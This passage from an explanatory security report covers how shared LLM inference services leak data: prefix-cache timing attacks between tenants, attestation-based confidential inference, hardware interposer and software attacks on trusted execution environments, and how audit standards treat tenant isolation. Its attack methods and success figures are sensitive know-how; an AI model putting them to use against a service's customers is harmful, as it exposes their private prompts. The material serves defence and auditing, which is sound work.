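Their model follows how common engines schedule work. The engine runs in steps with a fixed token budget, takes requests in order of arrival and never sits idle while work is waiting. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and the attacker sends a 1,000-token probe, followed by two unrelated requests, the first of 1,000 tokens and the second of 900. If the probe is not in the cache, it fills the first step together with the 1,000-token request, and the last request waits for the second step. If the probe is in the cache, the engine skips nearly all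 of it, and both other requests fit into the first step. The timing of the last request therefore shows the attacker whether the probe was cached, even if the operator delays the reply to the probe itself.

On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Every queued request gets the full time saving.

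Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's "advantage", which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of giving that answer when it is not. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. They replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on one server at up to half its capacity. Timing one probe together with its surrounding requests gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. For a 1,024-token text, timing only the probe never gave an advantage above 0.19 under load. This fits Abu Bakar's finding that load hides the probe's own timing, but the surrounding requests can still reveal whether the text is cached.

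Sun and Xiao did not test the attack on a commercial service. It needs a quick burst of requests, such as 51 within 76 milliseconds for a 1,024-token text at half capacity. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server discarded the victim's text before the probe arrived. The attack can only confirm a guess, not reconstruct an unknown prompt. If one guess in 1,000 is in the cache, the measured error rates guarantee only that at least 14% of positive answers are correct.

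It still defeats several of the defences above. KVGov adds random delays that typically vary by about 20 milliseconds, but the attacker's advantage stayed above 0.98 under load. On an idle server, reducing that advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. Against CacheSolidarity, the attack detected the first reuse between users with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags leaked too, because their position affects how much of a later prompt the engine can reuse.

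CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection when the server is so busy that cache hits and misses look alike. Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity with the protection always on, but their results suggest that switching it off is unsafe, because the decision depends only on the timing of the request that hits the cache.

Sharing even public documents can reveal private questions. Many applications search a document collection for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt. In one test, the attacker knew when the victim asked something and had to identify which of four passages the application had retrieved first. The attacker chose correctly 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. CachePrune's strictest mode still shares retrieved passages, so it would not prevent this attack.

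Sun and Xiao then prove a general limit. Let ε be the largest advantage that the operator is willing to allow, k the number of other accounts that wrote a text, and R the range of possible values of some benefit, such as response time. The average benefit that a tenant gets from those accounts' use of the text is then at most:

```
R × k × ε
```

If response times range over one second, one other account wrote the text, and the operator allows an advantage of 0.01, a tenant can gain at most 10 milliseconds on average. With 99 other accounts, the limit rises to 990 milliseconds, which is barely a restriction, though the theorem does not show that any system can achieve such a gain. If the operator allows no leakage, the gain is zero however many accounts wrote the text. This is because a tenant notices a benefit only through its own responses, and it can use anything it notices there as a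 signal.

The theorem shows that tenants cannot have both perfect secrecy and faster responses from each other's cached prompts. It covers accounts that stay within ordinary rate limits and assumes that the victim's later behaviour does not reveal the content.

The operator can still keep some of the savings. Sun and Xiao describe an engine that skips the cached work but holds each response until it would have been ready without sharing between tenants. The GPU sits idle for the time saved, which reduces the electricity bill but does not let the server handle more customers. The engine must also add small pauses because it cannot determine exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. At full load, these pauses use up the time saved by one 1,024-token cache hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

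They recommend using a separate salt for each group of users who trust each other, and offering wider sharing only as an explicit choice with its risk stated. A reseller or application has to pass on the boundaries between its own users, because the operator sees only one account.

The limit applies to text that other tenants put into the cache. An operator could load a public preamble itself and keep it there permanently, whether or not anyone uses it. A hit on that text would reveal nothing about other tenants, and the 100 tenants in the example could share one copy of their 3,000 tokens. This approach would suit published instructions but not a confidential system prompt, because any customer could use cache hits to test guesses at its text.

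### Other timing and packet-size signals

Besides learning whether a prompt is in the cache, a co-tenant can estimate how full the shared KV cache is. Sun and Xiao cite an attack in which a customer makes this estimate from the pace of its own output tokens, then times a flood of requests to slow the service for everyone. Separate salts do not prevent this, because the tenants still share memory.

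Other attacks don't require an account with the provider, but the attacker must be able to watch the victim's encrypted connection, for example from the same Wi-Fi network or at an internet provider. The packet-length attack by Weiss and colleagues, described earlier, is one example. Microsoft's Whisper Leak (2025) uses packet sizes and the time between packets to infer whether a conversation is about a particular topic.

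Speculative decoding can give the same observer another clue, because predictable text tends to arrive in larger or faster bursts than surprising text. This happens because the main model accepts more of the drafted tokens when the text is predictable. Pennas and colleagues cite Carlini and Nasr's *Remote timing attacks on efficient language model inference* (2024) as evidence that such variations can leak sensitive information. To hide these changes in pace, the service would have to send output at a steady rate, which delays some of it. Padding the packets would not hide them.

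Attacks on a processor's hardware caches require the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model, so they are mainly a risk on personal computers and on cloud servers that several customers share.

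## Confidential inference with secure hardware and attestation

Cache salts and separate networks can keep tenants from reading each other's prompts, but the operator can still read all of them. Confidential inference aims to prevent this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The customer's software sends a prompt to the TEE only after attestation succeeds. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

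### TEEs on processors and GPUs

On a server, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX can protect a single program rather than a whole virtual machine, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is abandoning it in favour of TDX.

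Most inference computation happens on the GPU, so the protection has to extend there. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes two ways to do this. The first uses a GPU with its own TEE features, such as NVIDIA's H100. Such a GPU keeps unencrypted data only in its private memory, encrypts whatever it exchanges with the CPU, and disables debugging tools that could expose the data. The second uses a GPU without these features, and the host's hardware lets only the TEE communicate with it. Data then travels to the GPU unencrypted, and the paper describes this approach as "not airtight".

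The paper does not cover the links between GPUs, which is a significant gap for large models.

### One confidential request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, defines the roles in attestation in RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that has to prove what it is running, and its proof is called evidence. A verifier checks the evidence against reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce. The verifier also needs endorsements, in which the hardware's maker vouches for the keys that signed the evidence. The relying party then uses the verifier's result to decide whether to hand over a secret.

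*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source research prototype in which the attester is an inference server with an Intel processor and an H100. The verifier is Intel Trust Authority, an online service, and the relying party is the customer's own client software. A request proceeds as follows:

1. When the confidential virtual machine starts, the processor calculates hashes of the software it loads. These are the measurements.
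2. The server generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign a report on their state. The server includes a hash that commits to its public key in the processor's report.
4. The verifier checks both reports and issues one signed token that covers them.
5. The client checks the token's signature, compares its contents with a list of acceptable values, and confirms that the public key it received matches the hash.
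6. The client encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the server's private key can read it. A gateway forwards the encrypted prompt to the server.
7. The server decrypts the prompt inside the TEE, runs the model and encrypts the answer. Before sending it, the server erases the prompt and its KV cache entries.

Without the hash in step 3, an attacker between client and server could pass on a genuine token with a different public key and then read the prompt.

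The company that owns the model can also be a relying party, because it may not want the operator to copy the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how attestation can protect them. The operator stores the model in encrypted form. When the confidential virtual machine starts, it sends its evidence to a key broker. The broker has an attestation service check the evidence, and releases the decryption key into the protected memory only if the check succeeds.

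Customers can protect prompts with a key service in the same way. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the service's release policy can give themselves the key. If the operator runs the key service, customers must again trust the operator.

Security also depends on which attestation values the client accepts. The OpenPcc prototype accepts processors that Intel's service reports as "OutOfDate", meaning they may lack security fixes. The paper lists a digest of the virtual machine's firmware among the prototype's processor-side checks, but it is unclear whether the client also checks a digest of the serving engine. If it does not, an operator could change the engine without the client detecting it.

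Tying attestation to an encrypted connection has proved difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to the internet's standard encryption protocol. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and with all seven, an attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert its data to a malicious one. This is possible because the evidence identifies the software but not the particular machine or its location. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

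OpenPcc binds the server's key to the attestation evidence and encrypts the prompt with a key derived from the server's key, so redirecting the traffic alone should not expose the prompt. An attacker who had extracted the keys of one genuine machine could still impersonate an attested server.

### What the protection costs

*OpenPcc* measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter model on a single H100. The comparison system used the same gateway and serving engine, with hardware protection switched off. The tests covered 16 combinations of prompt length (32 to 1,024 tokens) and batch size (1 to 64 requests).

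The median increase in time to first token was 6.7%, and it was below 10% in 11 of the 16 combinations. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single request of 32 tokens, which involved little other work to mask the fixed overhead. For 64 requests of 1,024 tokens, time to first token rose only from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds. Output after the first token was typically 3.8% slower. These results are consistent with the measurement that Zhou and colleagues cite.

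Attestation takes about two seconds, but the client does not have to repeat it for every request because a token remains valid for five minutes. In that time, a client sending 128-token requests one after another could complete about 200, so attestation would add about 11 milliseconds to each.

Erasing the KV cache after every request may add more delay than OpenPcc's measured overhead, because later messages in the same conversation can no longer reuse the cache. In Addagada's measurements, described earlier, reusing a prefix of 2,119 tokens saved about 117 milliseconds. OpenPcc's median overhead would add about 10 milliseconds to the same uncached request. This comparison is rough because the two systems used different hardware and models. A service could instead keep the cache for one customer's session, with a separate salt for each session, but prompts would then stay in memory longer.

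Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid the need to trust a TEE, but it is still far too slow. *OpenPcc* cites one such system, THOR, which produces about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 128-token answer would take more than ten minutes.

### What the designs protect and who can check them

"Confidential inference" can refer to protecting the prompts, the model or both. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the service provider decrypts each prompt when it arrives and then passes it to the TEE. This can protect the model's weights from the provider, but the provider can still read every prompt. Customers who want to keep prompts from the provider need them to stay encrypted until they are inside the TEE.

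Customers also need a way to know what the software in the TEE does, since an attested program could still copy prompts to a log. The strongest option in the paper is to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone can compile it and get an identical program. The measurement in the attestation then corresponds to code that outsiders can read. If only the model's owner and the cloud provider can see the code, customers have to trust one of them. The paper describes a reference design rather than a service that customers can buy.

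Since 2024, Apple has run a large service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. *OpenPcc* objects that Apple makes the chips, runs the service and vouches for both, so users have no independent party to rely on.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, partly answers this objection. Apple now also runs the service in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For any component that could be abused to leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, to make it harder for anyone to slip in a tampered one. It promises to publish all the software in binary form and give security researchers access to live test machines.

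Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and published binaries are harder to examine than source code. InfoQ (2026) notes that the service on Google Cloud began as a preview and that Apple's own data centres remain in use alongside it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* reports that neither its source code nor its binaries are public. Companies that run their own inference server on Google's machines can check more. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced open-source tools that encrypt prompts from the customer's application to an inference server inside a TEE. Customers of Google's Confidential Space can also have Intel, rather than Google, verify the attestation evidence.

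Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) cites Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as an example of a cloud service that can offer a proprietary model without decrypting the weights outside a verified trusted execution environment (TEE). Red Hat is working with Tinfoil, an open-source project, on a design in which the model's owner checks the TEE before releasing the key to the weights, and the user checks it before sending a prompt.

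| Design | What it protects | From whom | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic (reference design) | Prompts, model weights or both | Each party from the others | Source code and build, if the parties publish them |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Prompts and answers | Staff of Apple and Google | Published binaries and live test machines |
| Google Private AI Compute | Prompts and answers | Google's staff | Very little |
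| Google Cloud's tools for confidential servers | Prompts, answers and the customer's model | Google's staff | Evidence that Intel can verify, and the encryption tools' source code |
| Azure AI Confidential Inferencing | Model weights and prompts | The cloud's administrators | Attestation of the TEE |
| OpenPcc (research prototype) | Prompts and answers | The operator and its cloud provider | Source code, build and attestation |

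*OpenPcc*'s own table of ratings conflicts with the paper's text. For example, the table gives Google full marks for separating the operator from whoever vouches for the hardware, but the text criticises Google for combining the two.

### Many tenants in one TEE

A TEE protects tenants from the operator but not from each other. Suppose 32 customers check the attestation of the same confidential server and send it prompts over separate encrypted connections. Inside the TEE, the serving engine decrypts the prompts, processes them in one batch and stores their KV caches in one pool of memory. The hardware treats the engine as a single program that may read all 32 customers' data.

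If the engine gave one customer cache pages left over from another, as happened at Cloudflare, the TEE would not prevent the leak. The server would encrypt the leaked data and send it to the wrong customer. Timing leaks from shared prefix caches would also remain unless the engine salted the cache or erased it after each request.

Giving each tenant a separate TEE with its own GPU would solve this, but the operator could no longer batch different tenants' requests. Apple takes two smaller steps within a shared system. It uses a separate process to first read each request's network data, where an attacker's malformed input would arrive, and it frequently restarts the shared inference software so that an intruder could not stay in it for long. Neither measure separates requests that the inference software is processing at the same time.

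The break-in at NEAR AI, which sells confidential inference on open models, shows why the software inside the TEE matters. On November 8, 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's inference servers. Unlike the memory-reuse bugs described earlier, this flaw gave the intruder control of the engine. According to NEAR AI, the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

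Attestation can establish that a server has genuine hardware with its protections switched on, and that it started the expected software. NEAR AI's server may well have met all of these conditions, because the flaw was in the expected software. The processor measures software as it loads, so code that an intruder runs inside a program after it has started does not alter those measurements. Customers who connected during the break-in would probably have received valid attestation evidence.

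NEAR AI publishes the code for its confidential inference system, which lets customers confirm what is running. But a large program like SGLang can still have undiscovered flaws even when its code is open to inspection. The company now says it will analyse the inference software's security as rigorously as the TEE's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had warned in 2025 that a flaw in any software inside the TEE endangers everything there.

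The intruder also reached systems outside the TEE. They downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat service, as well as chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system without TEE protection. NEAR AI does not explain how the intruder got from the inference server to these systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting a TEE connect only to the few services it needs, which would make it harder for an intruder to reach other systems from it.

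An intruder inside the engine might also steal keys. An OpenPcc server uses the same private key for as long as it runs, so someone who copied the key could decrypt any traffic they had recorded since the server started. Apple keeps such keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. This would make the keys harder to steal, but an intruder could still read the prompts the engine was processing.

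Attestation is more useful once a fix exists. After the operator installs the fix, clients can remove the old version's measurement from their list of accepted measurements and refuse to send prompts to any server still running that version. The model's owner must also stop releasing keys to the old version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that otherwise an attacker could start the vulnerable version, pass attestation and exploit the known flaw.

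### Physical attacks on the hardware

Researchers have also broken the TEEs themselves. Three attacks published in 2025 and one from September 2026 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The attacker needs physical access to the inside of the server to install the interposer, and must also control the server's software.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Method | Main results |
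|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Observes memory traffic | Extracted an Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses | Read and changed SGX data; allowed backdoors in AMD's confidential virtual machines |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Observes memory traffic | Extracted attestation keys on Intel systems and signing keys from an AMD one |
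| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards memory writes | Read protected data and forged attestation on Intel TDX; also affects AMD SEV-SNP |

The WireTap attack on Intel SGX (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) extracted the key in 45 minutes (SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*). It worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) then extended the method to the DDR5 memory in current servers.

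Both attacks exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker can learn what certain known values look like and recognise them later without breaking the encryption. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel system's attestation key this way by watching the system create a single signature. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a missing security fix does not explain the attack.

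With such a key, an attacker can sign false evidence for any computer and present an unprotected machine as a TEE. The attacker could extract the key from a server they bought, so they do not need access to the server that a victim normally uses. Chuang and colleagues also presented NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection. To obtain real prompts, an attacker would still have to divert customers to the false server, which an operator could do easily because it already controls where requests go.

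Battering RAM and DDRop are attacks that actively interfere with memory. On AMD systems, Battering RAM bypassed the fixes for an earlier attack and could plant a backdoor in a protected virtual machine, according to The Hacker News (2025). Changes in DDR5 blocked its method (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to interfere with DDR5 memory.

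Their interposer makes the memory module silently ignore a write. The old contents remain and still decrypt correctly, so the processor accepts them as current. On Intel TDX, the team used this to take control of the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can reach. They could then start a virtual machine with a backdoor and get it through attestation by replacing its measurement with that of a legitimate one. They could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form, and restore the original data to hide the attack.

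Intel and AMD do not treat attacks with an interposer as flaws in their products. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption, and it maintained that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no fix for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

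Intel recommended an optional setting called cryptographic integrity, which gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM but only partial protection against DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues could read a victim's memory only with the setting off, which is the default, but they could forge attestation with it on or off.

The manufacturers have been open about this limit, but it weakens the main selling point of confidential inference, because the operator owns the building and its technicians open servers as part of their work. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server. A TEE can still make it much harder for a remote administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the host, to read prompts, but customers have to rely on the operator's locks, guards and staff checks for protection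 against someone who can open the server.

They can at least try to confirm that their server is in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to verify a machine's location or accept only processors on an approved list. Apple's record of its machines at Google could serve the same purpose if Apple's devices reject any machine not on it. Such a list would exclude a server that an attacker bought and tampered with at home, but it would not detect an interposer that a technician installed in an approved server.

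### Attacks through software

An attacker who controls the host's software can sometimes defeat a TEE without physical access to the machine. The attacker could be the operator, or a tenant who has escaped from an ordinary virtual machine on the same host.

*Mior* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD SEV-SNP. When the system starts, a security processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The attacker reroutes the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks succeed even though the real table is not in place. The host can then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines, and forge attestation reports. In *SKYFALL*, a malicious host also gains access to data from AMD's confidential virtual machines, by recovering traces left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned that flaw a public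 vulnerability number, CVE-2026-40671, which it did not need to do for an attack outside its stated limits.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from how programs in a confidential virtual machine used memory. For example, a program that looks up each word of a prompt in a table touches different parts of memory for different words. Intel says developers can prevent this leak by writing the software inside the TEE so that its memory use does not depend on secrets. For a confidential inference service, that work would fall to whoever maintains the serving engine and its supporting software. Apple does not rely on the TEE alone to stop a malicious host. It also lets researchers inspect the host's own software and removes privileged access to it.

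## What security standards and certifications require

Attestation lets a customer check some facts about a server directly, but few inference services offer it. Most business customers rely on outside auditors instead, asking for a provider's security certificates before signing a contract. How much a customer can learn about tenant isolation from a certificate depends on the standard's requirements and on which systems the auditor examined.

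### Standards, catalogues, reports and certificates

A standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements, usually marked by the word "shall", or advice, marked by "should". A control is a single requirement that an auditor can check, such as a rule that customers' networks must be separate. A control catalogue is a list of controls from which each organisation selects the ones that suit its risks. After an audit, the auditor may write a report that describes the tests and their results. A certificate confirms that the organisation meets a standard but does not describe the tests.

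The best-known certificate in this field is for ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation finds its security risks, chooses controls and checks that they work. An annex lists 93 controls, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, explains them. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision, and it records its choices in a "statement of applicability".

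Statements of applicability can be very brief. In Sophos' *ISO 27017 2025 Statement of Applicability* (2025), the entry for separating customers' virtual environments consists of a "Yes" and a cross in one column. This commits Sophos, a security company, to the control but doesn't show that the control works, which a statement of applicability isn't meant to do.

An auditor could accept strong or weak evidence for the same control, and the certificate would look the same. For example, if a provider must stop customers from reading each other's leftover data, a written policy shows only that the provider intends to clear memory. A configuration file shows that the right setting was on when the auditor looked. A test in which one account tries to recover text planted by another comes much closer to showing that the separation works.

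An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants published in 2017. The provider describes its system and controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. The main criterion on access, CC6.1, requires access controls over protected information but does not specify how to separate tenants, so two providers can both receive clean reports after very different tests.

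### What "in scope" means for an inference service

The scope of an audit is the set of services, systems and locations that the auditor examined. Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27017:2015 Certificate* (2025), for example, comes with a list of the services it covers. The certificate gives no assurance about Salesforce products that are not on the list.

The boundaries of an inference service are harder to define because a request may pass through several companies. A provider that rents its GPUs might have a certificate that covers its own offices, gateway and software but treats the GPU cloud as a supplier. In the most serious case SemiAnalysis found, the weakness was in the GPU cloud's cluster, so an audit limited to the inference provider's own systems could have missed it. A SOC 2 report can explicitly exclude a supplier's controls, which is called a carve-out. The customer then also needs the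 supplier's report.

An audit also covers only a fixed period. The Cloudflare leak involved a model launched in August, so an audit covering the year to the end of June could not have tested that model, even if Workers AI as a whole was in scope. Providers add models and change engine settings far more often than they are audited, so a customer should ask how the provider checks tenant separation between audits.

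### Tenant separation in ISO/IEC 27017

ISO/IEC 27001 has two relevant controls, one on segregating networks (8.22) and one on deleting information that an organisation no longer needs (8.10), but neither is specific to tenants. ISO/IEC 27017 adds guidance for cloud services. Its second edition, published in July 2026, replaced the 2015 edition (ISO, 2026).

The new edition of ISO/IEC 27017 adds four controls to the general 93, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27017* (2026), a commentary on the standard. The one on tenants is 8.35, "Segregation in virtual computing environments", which IsecT summarises as keeping tenants isolated from each other and protecting the provider's platform from them. In the final draft, partly available through iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 27017*, this control has the same title as control CLD.9.5.1 in the 2015 edition.

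ITU's *Cloud computing*, a collection from the United Nations telecommunications agency, reprints the 2015 text, which states that a customer's virtual environment should be protected from other customers. Someone who rents a virtual machine clearly has such an environment, but a customer who only sends prompts to a shared endpoint may not. The accompanying guidance is broader, stating that the provider of any service with several tenants should ensure "appropriate isolation of resources used by different tenants". Those resources can reasonably be read to include pages of KV cache.

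The 2015 guidance describes how a provider can separate customers' information within one physical storage area by controlling access to the table that records what belongs to whom. A serving engine's table of cache pages is comparable, but controlling access to it would not have prevented the Cloudflare leak, because the engine assigned pages correctly but did not clear them.

ITU reprints the same edition's useful recommendation that the provider help customers verify network segregation where appropriate. A GPU cloud that followed this advice might have let customers run the diagnostic command that exposed the open InfiniBand partition in the SemiAnalysis tests.

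ISO/IEC 27017 gives advice on cloud security controls, and IsecT reports that ISO does not intend to write a requirements standard for certifying the security of cloud providers. Providers can instead obtain certificates for ISO/IEC 27001. A "27017 certificate" like Salesforce's generally means that an auditor also assessed the cloud controls during ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Salesforce's certificate is for the 2015 edition and runs until January 2027, so customers should check which edition a provider's certificate refers to.

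IsecT also criticises the standard for treating cloud services as a relationship between one provider and one customer. The criticism is fair for inference, where a prompt may go from an application through a marketplace and an inference provider to a rented GPU. Control 5.39 in the new edition covers agreements with a "cloud service partner", which may help, but each company still has to pass the boundaries between its customers on to the next company.

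### The Cloud Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a catalogue of security controls called the Cloud Controls Matrix, currently at version 4.1. The tenant control in version 4.0, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *IVS-06*, requires providers to design and configure their systems so that each tenant's access is "appropriately segmented and segregated, monitored and restricted from other tenants".

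The word "appropriately" can be read in many ways. The implementation guidance accepts definitions of segmentation that range from "total isolation" to partial logical separation of important assets, sensitive data and sessions. A provider that gives each customer separate servers and one that relies on a tenant label inside a shared engine could both claim to comply. This flexibility is reasonable for a catalogue that covers everything from email to data centres, but a customer cannot tell from the control alone which type of separation a provider uses.

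### NIST's controls on shared resources and hidden channels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US government agencies use. Several controls in its fifth revision are more precise than those in the commercial standards.

Control SC-4 requires an organisation to prevent unauthorised and unintended transfers of information through shared resources. According to the explanation reproduced in *SC-4 Information in Shared System Resources*, it applies when a new user gets access to resources "after those resources have been released back to the system". The stale cache pages in the Cloudflare leak fit this description well.

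SC-4's exclusion of "information remanence" gives an operator only a weak argument that the control does not cover the leak. The explanation defines remanence as what is left of nominally deleted data, so the operator would have to count releasing a page as deleting it. The explanation also says that SC-4's subject is called "object reuse" in other contexts, and the standard example of that problem is reusing memory without clearing it.

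SC-4 expressly excludes covert channels, including timing channels (CSF Tools, *SC-4*). These fall under SC-31, which says the organisation must look for possible covert storage or timing channels and estimate how much information they could carry (CSF Tools, *SC-31*).

SC-31 only partly fits prefix caching. Strictly speaking, a covert channel requires a deliberate sender, as when two cooperating programs passed data between parts of a divided GPU. A customer whose prompt is in a shared cache does not cooperate with the attacker. A competent analysis of covert timing channels would probably still identify the cache as a channel, because two cooperating tenants could use it to communicate.

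The required estimate could then be misleading. If each probe gives a yes-or-no answer and an account is limited to 60 requests a minute, an attacker using one account can learn at most one bit per second. One bit is enough to confirm that somebody recently asked about a particular bank account, but an assessor who thinks in terms of stolen files might dismiss that rate as negligible.

Few organisations have to do this analysis. NIST groups its controls into low, moderate and high baselines, which are starting sets chosen by how much harm a system's failure would cause. STIGViewer, a reference site, places SC-4 in the moderate and high baselines, but myctrl.tools lists SC-31 in none of the three. Owners can add SC-31 voluntarily, but a system can meet even the high baseline without anyone having checked it for timing channels. An optional extension, SC-31(1), calls for testing whether the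 channels are exploitable.

The third relevant control, SC-39, requires a separate execution domain for each running process. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-39 Mappings* explains that a system can achieve this by giving each process its own range of memory addresses. This protects programs from each other, but a serving engine that handles 500 tenants can be a single process, and the operating system then meets SC-39 without separating the tenants. SC-39 belongs to the low baseline, according to Tarleton State University's *SC-39*, so it applies widely. The university's own version requires it only "where feasible", which shows how an organisation can soften a control when it turns the catalogue into local policy.

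The catalogue's general control for networks, AC-4, requires organisations to enforce their rules about where information may flow. A partition connecting tenants that should be separate would breach it.

### Six-monthly attacks under PCI DSS

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is relevant to inference when, for example, a shop's support assistant includes card numbers in its prompts. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is version 4.0.1. *How to Prepare for PCI DSS 4.0 Penetration Testing Requirements* (2026), from BreachLock, which sells penetration tests, still treated that version as current in August.

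Appendix A1 covers providers with several tenants. Under A1.1.3, each customer must be able to access only the resources allocated to it. A1.1.4 requires the provider to confirm through penetration testing, at least every six months, that the separation between customers works. In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. WithPCI's *A1.1.4* notes that the testing requirement was only a best practice until March 31, 2025. It has been mandatory since then.

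These tests are in addition to those under requirement 11.4.6, which cover the barrier between the systems that hold card data and other networks, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. Service providers must test that barrier every six months and after any change to it. A provider could pass the 11.4.6 tests while its customers could still read each other's data inside the card systems, which is why A1.1.4 matters.

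Of these tenant-separation controls, A1.1.4 has the strictest evidence requirement, because someone must try to break the separation on a fixed schedule. By comparison, for A1.1.1, which covers logical separation between the provider and its customers, the assessor examines documents and configurations and interviews staff, according to WithPCI.

It is less clear whether the appendix covers a shared inference endpoint. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1*, it applies where customers manage their own environment or have administrative control over their own segment. A GPU cloud that rents out clusters clearly qualifies. On a shared endpoint, a customer may manage API keys, workspaces and retention settings but does not control the engine, so a provider could argue that these settings do not amount to an environment.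 Applying the appendix seems more sensible for a workspace with its own administrators and cache, but a customer that sends card data should get the provider's interpretation in writing.

Even a good test every six months can miss a short-lived fault. The Cloudflare leak lasted 14 days, so a test on a random day in a six-month period would have had about a 1 in 13 chance of falling within it. To detect the leak, the testers would also have had to send a prompt too long for the cache.

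### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance also has a catalogue for AI, the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 appeared in June 2026 with separate guidance for cloud providers, model providers, application providers, customers and "orchestrated service providers", which run the platforms between the model and the application. The accompanying materials include a questionnaire, guidelines for auditors and mappings to other frameworks such as the EU AI Act, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026).

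The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) contains the tenant control, I&S-06. The control's wording is similar to that in the older cloud matrix, but the guidelines give auditors more specific steps. Auditors should verify that network and logical barriers prevent unauthorised access to other tenants' systems and data, and review evidence that the provider regularly tests those barriers. They should also check that monitoring can detect a breach of the boundary and that the provider has a plan for responding to one. The guidelines do not specify how often to run the tests or what testing a serving engine would involve.

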